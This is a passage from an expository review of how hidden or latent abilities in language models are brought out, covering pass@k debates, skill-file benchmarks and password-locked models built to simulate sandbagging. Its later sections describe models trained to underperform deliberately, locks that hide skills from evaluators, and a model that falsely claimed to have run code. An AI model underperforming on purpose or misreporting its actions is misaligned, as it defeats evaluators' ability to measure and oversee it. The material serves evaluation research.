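p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

Suppose the hint raises the success rate to 50%. With ρ = 2, the model must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. With ρ = 10, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.002%. The inequality relates success rates for the same weights with and without the hint, so it does not prove that further training will transfer. It does identify hints that lead to successful attempts the model could plausibly make without them, and Xia and colleagues train a second model to write such hints.

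### Sharpening or adding

Most training runs use problems that the model can sometimes solve. Researchers disagree about whether such runs give a model new abilities or only make it more reliable at what it could already do ("sharpening").

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts per problem. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods don't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Fine-tuning on solutions from a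 stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful if we have only one attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

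Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted such gains and losses problem by problem, often with thousands of attempts at each. One of their main subjects was ProRL, a long reinforcement learning project that Liu and colleagues (2025) had presented as evidence that training can expand what a model can do. A later version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Overall, each of the eight trained models they examined lost more problems than it gained.

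Some individual tasks clearly support the idea of sharpening. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, however, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted.

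The base model often wrote a correct answer in a form that the checking program rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues also made the checking more lenient before they compared the models, because otherwise learning the expected format could be mistaken for learning to solve the problem.

Work from 2026 adds cases in which the trained model stays ahead at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 of them. The model trained briefly on these solutions and then with GRPO, and the cycle was repeated three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered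 it by 0.5 points. Because each cycle includes a teacher's solutions, the gain can't be attributed to rewards alone, but 20 solutions per cycle is far fewer than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations uses.

In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained a model on prompts that each included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. Pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on AIME 2025 and from 62.7% to 71.7% on AIME 2026. Of the 60 problems in the two exams, 13 went from no successes to some, and two went from some to none. The evidence is thin, because it rests on two training runs and the improvement did not appear on AIME 2024. Still, the drafts contained no correct solution to the problem the model was asked to solve, so it can't have copied one from them.

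These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues examined existing recipes, which rely mostly on problems the model can already solve some of the time. The recipes that extended a model's range deliberately included a way to get rewards on problems it could not yet solve, such as partial credit or a few worked solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that either outcome is possible, depending on the set-up.

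### What pass@k can settle

Sampling can prove that a base model is able to reach an answer, but failing to sample a sound solution is much weaker evidence that it can't. If the model produces one sound solution in 1,000 attempts, training that makes such solutions common has not created the ability from nothing.

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Wu and colleagues point out that a correct solution is therefore always possible, and training can only change how likely it is. If we allow unlimited attempts, the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything is true of every model and so uninformative. Yue and colleagues accept this and base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts, from 128 to about 1,000.

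A model that never succeeds in that many attempts may still have a small chance of success. After 128 failures on one problem, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 2.3%. After 1,024, the limit is 0.3%. In DELTA, 128 failures on each of 100 test problems put the average success rate below about 0.02%. Even a rate near that limit could produce a success every six training steps or so, since each step includes 768 attempts. Qu and colleagues, for example, chose problems that the model had failed 128 times, yet the same untrained model later had a pass@16 of 7.4% on them.

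Large numbers of attempts also create the opposite problem, because some successes are guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries, which is about what Deng's base model scored. Models do not guess uniformly, but pass@1024 on such problems can't distinguish a rare insight from luck. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did five of six on AIME 2024. Guessing is less of a concern in their programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

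Sharpening and adding are also hard to treat as opposites because making a model more reliable at steps it can already do may let it complete a task that was out of reach in practice. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about six times in a million, so a thousand attempts will probably all fail. If training raises each step to 99%, the model will succeed 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the tasks on which ProRL kept its lead.

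Pass@k fails to predict what training can achieve in at least one clear case. On the HAS problems, pass@128 was zero before training and close to 100% afterwards. If *The Flexibility Trap* is right that pass@k is in effect an upper limit, k must be far larger than the number of attempts anyone usually samples.

### Undiscoverable under which conditions?

Easier problems and partial credit helped the model learn to search star graphs and build Manufactoria programs without instructions for either task. It found the methods through rewards for results, although training on the hard problems with an all-or-nothing reward had failed. A claim that a model cannot discover a procedure from outcomes should therefore specify the training problems, the reward and the amount of training.

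Whether training succeeded depended on the training problems for star graphs and on the reward for HAS. The amount of training mattered too. In the successful HAS run, the success rate 400 steps after the switch was below 1%, and a researcher who stopped then could reasonably have called the run a failure.

The aids also differ in what someone has to know to provide them. Smaller graphs require only a program that generates graphs, and partial credit requires tests that detect correct behaviour. POPE requires the beginning of an actual solution, and Cai and colleagues' method requires a teacher that can solve some of the problems. Only the last two give the model part of a method. Someone who can't solve a problem may therefore still be able to bring out the skill in a model, by writing easier versions of the problem or checking the results.

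But the right aid can be hard to find. Two kinds of easy graph failed where a third worked, and one of two equally difficult Manufactoria families produced no progress. The warm-up that worked for HAS did not produce any full solutions on PREPEND. Another curriculum or a longer run might, or the task might be beyond a model of that size. A success rate that stays at zero is consistent with both explanations.

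## The same model with and without instructions

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it can't show what the model could have done beforehand with a good explanation. A more direct test is to keep the weights fixed and give the model the same task twice, once with a description of the method and once without.

### Human-written instructions

SkillsBench is the largest test of this kind. It tests agents, which are models connected to software (a harness) that lets them run programs and edit files. The help is a skill file, which is a folder of written instructions for one type of task, often with scripts, templates or reference material.

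*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks, for a total of 7,308 runs. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour, and a program checked each result. The agents worked without a skill file, with files written by people, or with files they had to write themselves before starting. Human-written files raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Self-written files, tested on five of the seven combinations, lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 percentage points compared with no file.

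Every combination gained at least 13.6 points from the human-written files, but the gain varied much more by field, from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. The healthcare figure is fragile because it comes from only two tasks, as *SkillsBench Review* points out.

A later version, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, most of them with newer models. The average rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The table shows six of the combinations. Its last column gives the share of the unaided failures that the instructions removed:

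g = (aided score − unaided score) / (100% − unaided score)

| Model and harness | Unaided score | Aided score | Gain in points | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
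| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

A model's unaided score is a poor predictor of how much instructions will help it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest without instructions and improved least with them, which suggests that not knowing the method was only a small part of its problem. MiniMax M2.7 started only slightly higher, but with instructions it did better than GLM 5.1 did without them.

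The gap persists in newer models. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model's pass rate was 45.5% without skill files and 56.4% with the human-written ones.

### What the files contain

One SkillsBench task is to use streamflow data to find the stations where a river is likely to flood. Without the skill file, agents passed 1.9% of the time. They usually failed because they made up their own thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The skill file names the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses for this, and gives the function calls for fitting it. With the file, agents passed 68.5% of the time. The distribution is standard in hydrology, so it was probably in the models' pretraining data. The models could already write the statistical code, but without the file they usually chose the wrong method.

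Other files do more than supply a method. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains in the later version. Some of the files for these tasks include a working script with sensible settings, which does part of the agent's work. Others give the exact file format the checking program requires, which helps an agent pass without improving its analysis. The 16.6 points therefore combine help with finding a method, carrying it out and passing the test.

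The choice of tasks also favours a large gain. In the later version, reviewers rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference, so the average doesn't estimate the gain on professional tasks in general. *SkillsBench Review* reports that the person who wrote the task had also submitted the skill file in every case it examined. One task concerns changes in hedge-fund holdings between two quarters of 2025, and its skill file has a script for comparing those same quarters. Li and colleagues say that contributors base the files on public sources or earlier experience, and that automated checks reject any that give away solutions.

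For these reasons, the review suggests that 16.2 points may be an upper bound on the benefit in ordinary use. But an expert who wanted a model to succeed at a particular task would also tailor the instructions to it. The SkillsBench gain is a better estimate of how much such tailored instructions help than of how much a general library would.

Li and colleagues did not compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain comes from more text in the prompt. The extra text seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, since self-written instructions brought none.

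### Instructions that make results worse

In the first version of SkillsBench, 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with human-written instructions. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task about merging category trees. In the later version, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with instructions, but none dropped by more than 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so a 7.4-point drop is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance.

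Li and colleagues compared individual runs to see what had gone wrong. Some files recommended a needlessly heavy method, and others led the agent away from a better approach it would have used by default. Others directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug when something failed.

*The Regression Tax* (2026) finds more harm in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. It separately counts the tasks that agents solve only with a skill file and those they solve only without one. The best files beat the others mainly by causing fewer new failures, not by enabling more new successes. Some files changed an agent's behaviour even though the agent never opened them, and some led agents to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

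An average gain can therefore understate how many new tasks the instructions help a model solve. If a model with instructions solves 25 out of 100 tasks that it used to fail, but fails 9 that it used to solve, the average gain is only 16 points. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should look at each task separately, with enough runs to rule out luck.

### Instructions a model writes for itself

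Li and colleagues concluded from the first version that models can't reliably write the instructions they would benefit from. Goedecke objects in *LLM-generated skills work, if you generate them afterwards* that the prompt told agents to write the instructions before attempting the task. Reasoning models already plan before they start, so the extra step gave them no new information. Goedecke recommends asking for the instructions after the agent has solved the problem. In Goedecke's example, a coding agent helped to alter a language model's internal features, and its first attempts used the wrong layer of the network. Instructions it wrote after getting the method to work let a fresh session do the same with another model, whereas instructions written at the start would have contained the mistake. *You're probably using Agent Skills wrong* makes the same criticism and mentions a successful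 informal rerun of the benchmark, but gives no figures.

The later version of SkillsBench does not answer this objection. One session is told to write the instruction files without solving the task, and a second session then attempts the task. Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these files than with none. Poor instructions explain only part of that deficit. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the files. In a Claude Code run, the agent produced a correct 3D export while preparing its instructions but did not submit it, because it had been told not to solve the task. It was still writing the instruction file when the run ended.

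Tao and colleagues' results support Goedecke. GPT-6 Luna passed 42.9% of tasks with files it wrote beforehand, slightly fewer than with none. It passed 60.7% when another copy of the model could try out a file, see the scores and revise it up to four times, compared with 56.4% with human-written files. This process resembles outcome supervision, except that the model writes down what worked and its weights stay the same.

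The overall score combines tasks with different results. On 13 tasks, GPT-6 Luna never succeeded alone but passed at least 40% of the time with human-written files. Its average pass rate on these tasks was 58.5% with the human files and 29.2% with the revised ones, so trial and error recovered about half of the gain from the human files. On 19 other tasks, the model always failed both alone and with the human files, but passed 30.5% of the time with the revised ones. Because Tao and colleagues grouped the tasks by these same results, the comparison makes the human files look better than they are on the 13 tasks and worse than they are on the 19.

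Even one round of revision can help. *SkillAxe* (2026) reports closing 47–67% of the gap between model-written and human-written files. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a score of 85.2% with an agent's own files, 81.2% with human ones and 74.9% with none, counting only tasks for which the agent managed to create a file.

The instructions can also come from a stronger model. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) turned a stronger model's verified attempts at a set of tasks into skill files and gave them to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the stronger model had solved. The researchers work for Zep AI, which sells the system, and their main tests did not include new tasks.

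### Choosing the right instructions

SkillsBench normally gives an agent only the skill files for its task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when they have to find the files themselves. The researchers collected 34,198 skill files from public sources and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

| Help available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
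|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored files, which the agent must read | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Tailored files, which the agent may read | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search of the public collection, without the tailored files | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No files | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Tailored files that the agent had to read raised scores by 17 to 21 points. General files that it had to find raised Claude's score by only three points and slightly lowered the other two. Agents often ignored useful files when reading was optional. Claude opened all the tailored files in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when Liu and colleagues added irrelevant files. But Li and colleagues found that agents in the later version of SkillsBench usually did open the files. The two studies used different models and harnesses, which may explain the difference.

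Adapting general files to the task recovered some of the lost benefit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks with no tailored files, searching for files and rewriting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

The top and bottom rows of the table come closest to testing whether a model can follow a method after being shown how. The result in the third row also depends on whether a useful file exists and whether the agent recognizes it, so a small gain there doesn't show that the model would struggle with instructions from an expert.

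### How much a hint gives away

Help can also be part of a worked solution. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave a model increasingly long openings of correct solutions to hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model's average success rate rose from 0.091 with no opening to 0.790 with the full solution. The paper aims to use hints to improve training, but the results also show how the same model performs with different amounts of help.

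A model can score much higher when given the opening of a solution because it has fewer steps left to get right. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right 79% of the time. It completes the whole solution with probability 0.79^10, or about 0.095, but if someone supplies the first nine steps, the probability is 0.79. These figures almost match the two ends of the measured curve, even though the model's chance of getting a step right never changed. The top of the curve therefore shouldn't be read as a hidden ability to solve 79% of these problems. Once the opening includes the final answer, the model may only need to copy it.

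Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a proof of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of the dot product of two vectors, a and b. A light hint gives the model a starting point, that the squared length of a − b can't be negative, but the model still has to do most of the proof. A heavy hint contains the full argument, which the model can repeat word for word.

In training, they give less weight to successes that depend on the hint. They weight each attempt by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. Xia and colleagues compare the same two probabilities to measure hint reliance. The average weight of a successful attempt equals the success rate without the hint divided by the rate with it. For the two ends of the curve, that is 0.091 / 0.790, or about 0.12.

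A single score with hints doesn't show how much the model had left to do, so the whole curve of score against hint length is more informative. If most of the rise comes from a short opening that names the approach, the model probably lacked only the idea. If the score rises steadily until the solution is almost complete, the model probably depends on the hints for most of the solution. A useful check would be to give the model the full solution to one problem and then test it on another that needs the same method.

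### Instructions in the training data

Instructions may also appear in a model's training data rather than in its prompt. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook and Sapora (2025) tested whether models can carry out such instructions. They fine-tuned language models on descriptions of procedures, including program source code and sets of rules for generating text.

The method separates learning how instructions in general relate to behaviour from learning the content of a particular set of instructions. The first includes, for example, learning how a line of code changes the value of a variable. A model that has learned this general relationship can sometimes carry out a new procedure after training only on its description.

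Models fine-tuned on descriptions of procedures could carry them out, but less reliably than when similar instructions were in the prompt. A model that read about a method in pretraining may therefore do better if the prompt also describes the method. The result also means that a model's score without instructions doesn't always measure its ability to discover a method, because it may have already learned from instructions in its training data.

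### Losing the thread of a long procedure

The agents in SkillsBench could run programs. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow simple arithmetic instructions without running any. Each prompt gave two starting numbers and a complete list of steps. In the example below, the starting numbers are 6 and 2.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
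|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the two starting numbers | 8 |
| 2 | Subtract the second starting number from the result of step 1 | 6 |
| 3 | Divide the result of step 2 by the second starting number | 3 |
| 4 | Multiply the results of steps 3 and 1 | 24 |
| 5 | Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4 | 18 |

A model given the instructions has nothing to discover, so it can fail only in carrying them out. Panda and colleagues tested 15 models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, on procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. It also fell by about 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones.

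The average hides large differences between models and between kinds of procedure. If every model made errors at the same constant rate, 63% accuracy over five steps would mean about 91% accuracy per step and only about 0.02% over 95 steps. The measured accuracy over 95 steps is a thousand times higher, probably because some models can handle long procedures of the easier kinds while others fail even on short ones. Size did not prevent large drops, since Kimi K2.5, the largest model, was among those whose accuracy fell by more than 55 points.

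Some errors had causes other than losing track of the steps. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers could account for up to about 25 points of the 43-point drop. Some of the arithmetic was also very hard. Repeated multiplication produced numbers with up to about 190 digits, and accuracy was 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Even so, several models wrote out fewer steps than the instructions required, and did so more often as the procedures got longer. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

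These results are good evidence that a model can be given the full method and still fail, but they don't show the limits of current models. The test included no commercial frontier models, and a model that could write a short program would avoid almost all the difficulty.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, had already raised the same issue with puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models did well with a few disks but failed completely with more. Even with the algorithm in the prompt, they failed at about the same number of disks.

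Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that models could write a program that printed the solution. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Varela and colleagues reran the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved very large river crossings once the impossible ones were removed, but they still struggled with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work through the moves in stages. Lawsen's criticism therefore explains the river-crossing failures but only part of the Tower of Hanoi result.

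A small error rate is enough to cause such a collapse. A model that gets 99% of moves right, and never notices a mistake, completes eight disks about 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model handle only about three more disks.

The models in the Apple experiment date from early 2025, so we can't infer much about late-2026 models from the size at which they failed. Better models should fail at larger sizes, but any model that writes out every move and doesn't correct its mistakes will fail at some size. That failure would be evidence of how reliable the model is, not of whether it understood the algorithm.

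### Where the gap is wide and where it reverses

The gap between finding an approach and following one is widest on tasks where success depends on a specialist's choice of method, data source or tool, and the rest is routine for a model that can program. These four tasks come from the later version of SkillsBench, and the scores are averages over all 18 combinations.

| Task | What the skill file supplies | Unaided score | Aided score |
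|---|---|---|---|
| Detect intrusions in network data | The data source and a quirk in reading it | 0% | 81.5% |
| Analyse hedge-fund filings | The filing format, where to look it up and how to compare quarters | 0% | 68.5% |
| Schedule factory jobs around machine downtime | How to state the constraints and set up a solver | 0% | 55.6% |
| Build pivot tables in Excel | The steps for a particular programming library | 1.9% | 40.7% |

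On three of these tasks, the models scored zero unaided, which gave no sign that they could do the work. Each zero covers 54 runs across 18 combinations that included some of the strongest models then available.

The gap is much smaller in mathematics (9.7 points) and software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8 points). Li and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which covers the first two fields well. Models often know the method already in those fields, so written instructions add less.

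The reverse happens in long calculations and the Tower of Hanoi, where the model has a complete method but fails to carry it out, so better instructions of the same kind can't help much. Smaller steps, checks on partial results or a program that does the repetitive work are more promising. A program can help only if a computer can carry out the steps, so a long procedure that needs judgment or physical work at each stage could remain difficult even with excellent instructions.

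## Stress tests of elicitation on deliberately hidden skills

On some SkillsBench tasks, models scored zero unaided even though they could do the work with instructions. An evaluator who sees a zero can try other prompts or fine-tuning, but can't know how much higher the score could go. To test elicitation methods, researchers therefore need a model whose best performance they already know. They can make one by training a model that is good at a task to do it badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to bring the skill back without the password.

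### How a password lock works

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced these models. A password-locked model learns from examples to answer like a strong model when the prompt includes the password and like a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming tests, the locked model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder with seven billion weights, and without the password it imitated Pythia-1B, which has one billion. The researchers had first trained Pythia to attempt the problems, so the locked model gave poor answers instead of ignoring the task.

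Because the password shows what the model can really do, researchers can calculate how much of the hidden skill another method restores. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, define recovery as

recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy when locked)

Suppose a model solves 10% of problems without the password and 45% with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 38%, it has recovered 28 of the 35 hidden percentage points, or 80%. Nobody can calculate this recovery rate for an ordinary model, because its full score is unknown.

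"Sandbagging" in that title means that a model deliberately underperforms. Not knowing a method is a separate cause of low scores.

### What a few demonstrations can restore

Greenblatt and colleagues locked pretrained models on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers from other sources, mostly GPT-4, because a real evaluator would not have the locked model's own best answers.

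On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. This is probably because of how much information each demonstration contains. An MMLU answer is a choice among four options, so it carries at most two bits and is easy for a model to memorize. A whole program shows the model much more clearly which of its two ways of answering to use.

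Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were unsuitable. For the task of explaining mistakes, the researchers had trained the strong model with reinforcement learning, which made it better than fine-tuning on reference explanations could. Fine-tuning the locked model on those explanations left a large gap between it and the strong model. Using the strong model's own demonstrations instead nearly closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability, however many they received.

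Training on demonstrations from one part of the locked material usually unlocked the rest. A model locked on both mathematics and programming improved at both after training on one of them, even when each had a different password. Demonstrations on subjects outside the lock's training data worked less well. Neither worked examples in the prompt nor simple attempts to persuade the model to stop hiding its skills helped, unless the prompt contained something very close to the password.

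The researchers also tested whether these locks were easy to undo because they were added at the end of training. They trained small transformers from scratch to apply a list of simple functions to four digits in sequence. Some networks learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number. However, these networks had also practised the full skill whenever the password was present.

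### Rewards without demonstrations

If nobody can demonstrate a task but a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. Recovery was worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was so bad at mathematics that training rarely had a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model had learned to write random tokens.

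Reinforcement learning stalled here as it did for Prakash and Buvanesh on large star graphs, but these researchers knew that the model had the skill, because the password revealed it. A reinforcement learning run that makes no progress is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Reinforcement learning was also easier in one respect in these experiments, because the weak models had been trained on the strong models' answers and so still made some successful attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden skill might give reinforcement learning even fewer successes to learn from.

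Poor demonstrations and rewards can work better together than separately. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to underperform in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They fine-tuned the models on a weaker model's demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that this recovered 88–99% of full performance. Fine-tuning disrupted the pattern of wrong answers, so the models began to produce correct ones, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

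### A second kind of lock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden skills harder to recover by adding circuit breaking to a password-locked model. Tan and colleagues describe circuit breaking as further training that pushes the model's internal state far from its earlier values whenever the password is absent.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden skill, but steering failed. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

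The success of prompting does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because the locks were different. A recovery score depends on the strength of both the lock and the method, so a method that recovers a skill hidden by one lock may fail on another.

Le and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about steering. They calculated the difference between a locked model's average internal states with and without the password, and used it as a scale for measuring the model's state. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the state about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the state, which may not be enough to reach this threshold. When Le and colleagues instead set the position directly to the unlocked value at a few chosen layers, they recovered 94–101%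 of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 11 password-locked models.

For these models, though, they found the unlocked position by running the model with the password. An evaluator without the password would need other examples of the model working at its best. The method also failed on circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues unlocked those by inserting a stored record of how the model had processed the password, and found that the password's exact content mattered surprisingly little.

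*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the locked models' accuracy after each method. "Base" models had only been pretrained before the researchers locked them, while "instruct" models had also learned to follow instructions.

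| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

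Worked examples did better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models but worse on the circuit-broken ones. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 17 percentage points in accuracy across five runs on the password-locked base model. An evaluator who tries only one method, or runs a method only once, may therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

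In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations tested elicitation under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models with 70 billion weights each and locked some of them, and another team had to work out which ones.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model. Prompting and fine-tuning on tasks that the lock didn't cover were both unreliable. But one demonstration sometimes also raised the scores of models with no lock. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

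Fine-tuning can improve an unlocked model for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it the expected answer format. A better score afterward therefore shows that the trained model can do more, but not that the original model was hiding a skill. Taylor and colleagues also caution that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

### Measuring how much training it takes

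The amount of training needed offers another clue, since bringing out an existing skill should take a smaller change than teaching a new one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model must change to reveal a capability by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with seven billion weights, 10,000 is about one in 700,000. The comparison is with a fully fine-tuned model rather than a skill that researchers have hidden, so some of the gap could still come from new learning.

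Another approach counts the information that a model takes from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this quantity, the excess description length, as

EDL = (sum of the model's errors on n examples, each measured before training on it) − n × (final model's average error on new examples)

The error on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, so EDL is in bits. Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and their error falls from 2 bits per example to 0.2. The first model's error drops to 0.2 right after the first example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model's error falls steadily over all 100 examples, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The second model had to learn far more from the data, even though the two models have the same scores before and after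 training.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Unlocking an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and often a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Such measurements could help evaluators judge how easily someone might unlock a skill.

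They are harder to use as proof that a skill already existed. EDL depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues note that learning an answer format can cause an early burst of improvement that has little to do with the skill. A small amount of information can also supply a missing part of a method, as the name of a statistical distribution did in the SkillsBench flood task.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They studied a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claimed to have run code. When they attached a small set of extra weights and trained only 5% of them on examples of this behaviour, it reached 64% of the level produced by training all the extra weights. The same limited training had no effect on two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in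 the model, but training all the extra weights taught it those as well. The amount of training therefore matters as much as the final result. These were things the model could already do but rarely did, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult skills.

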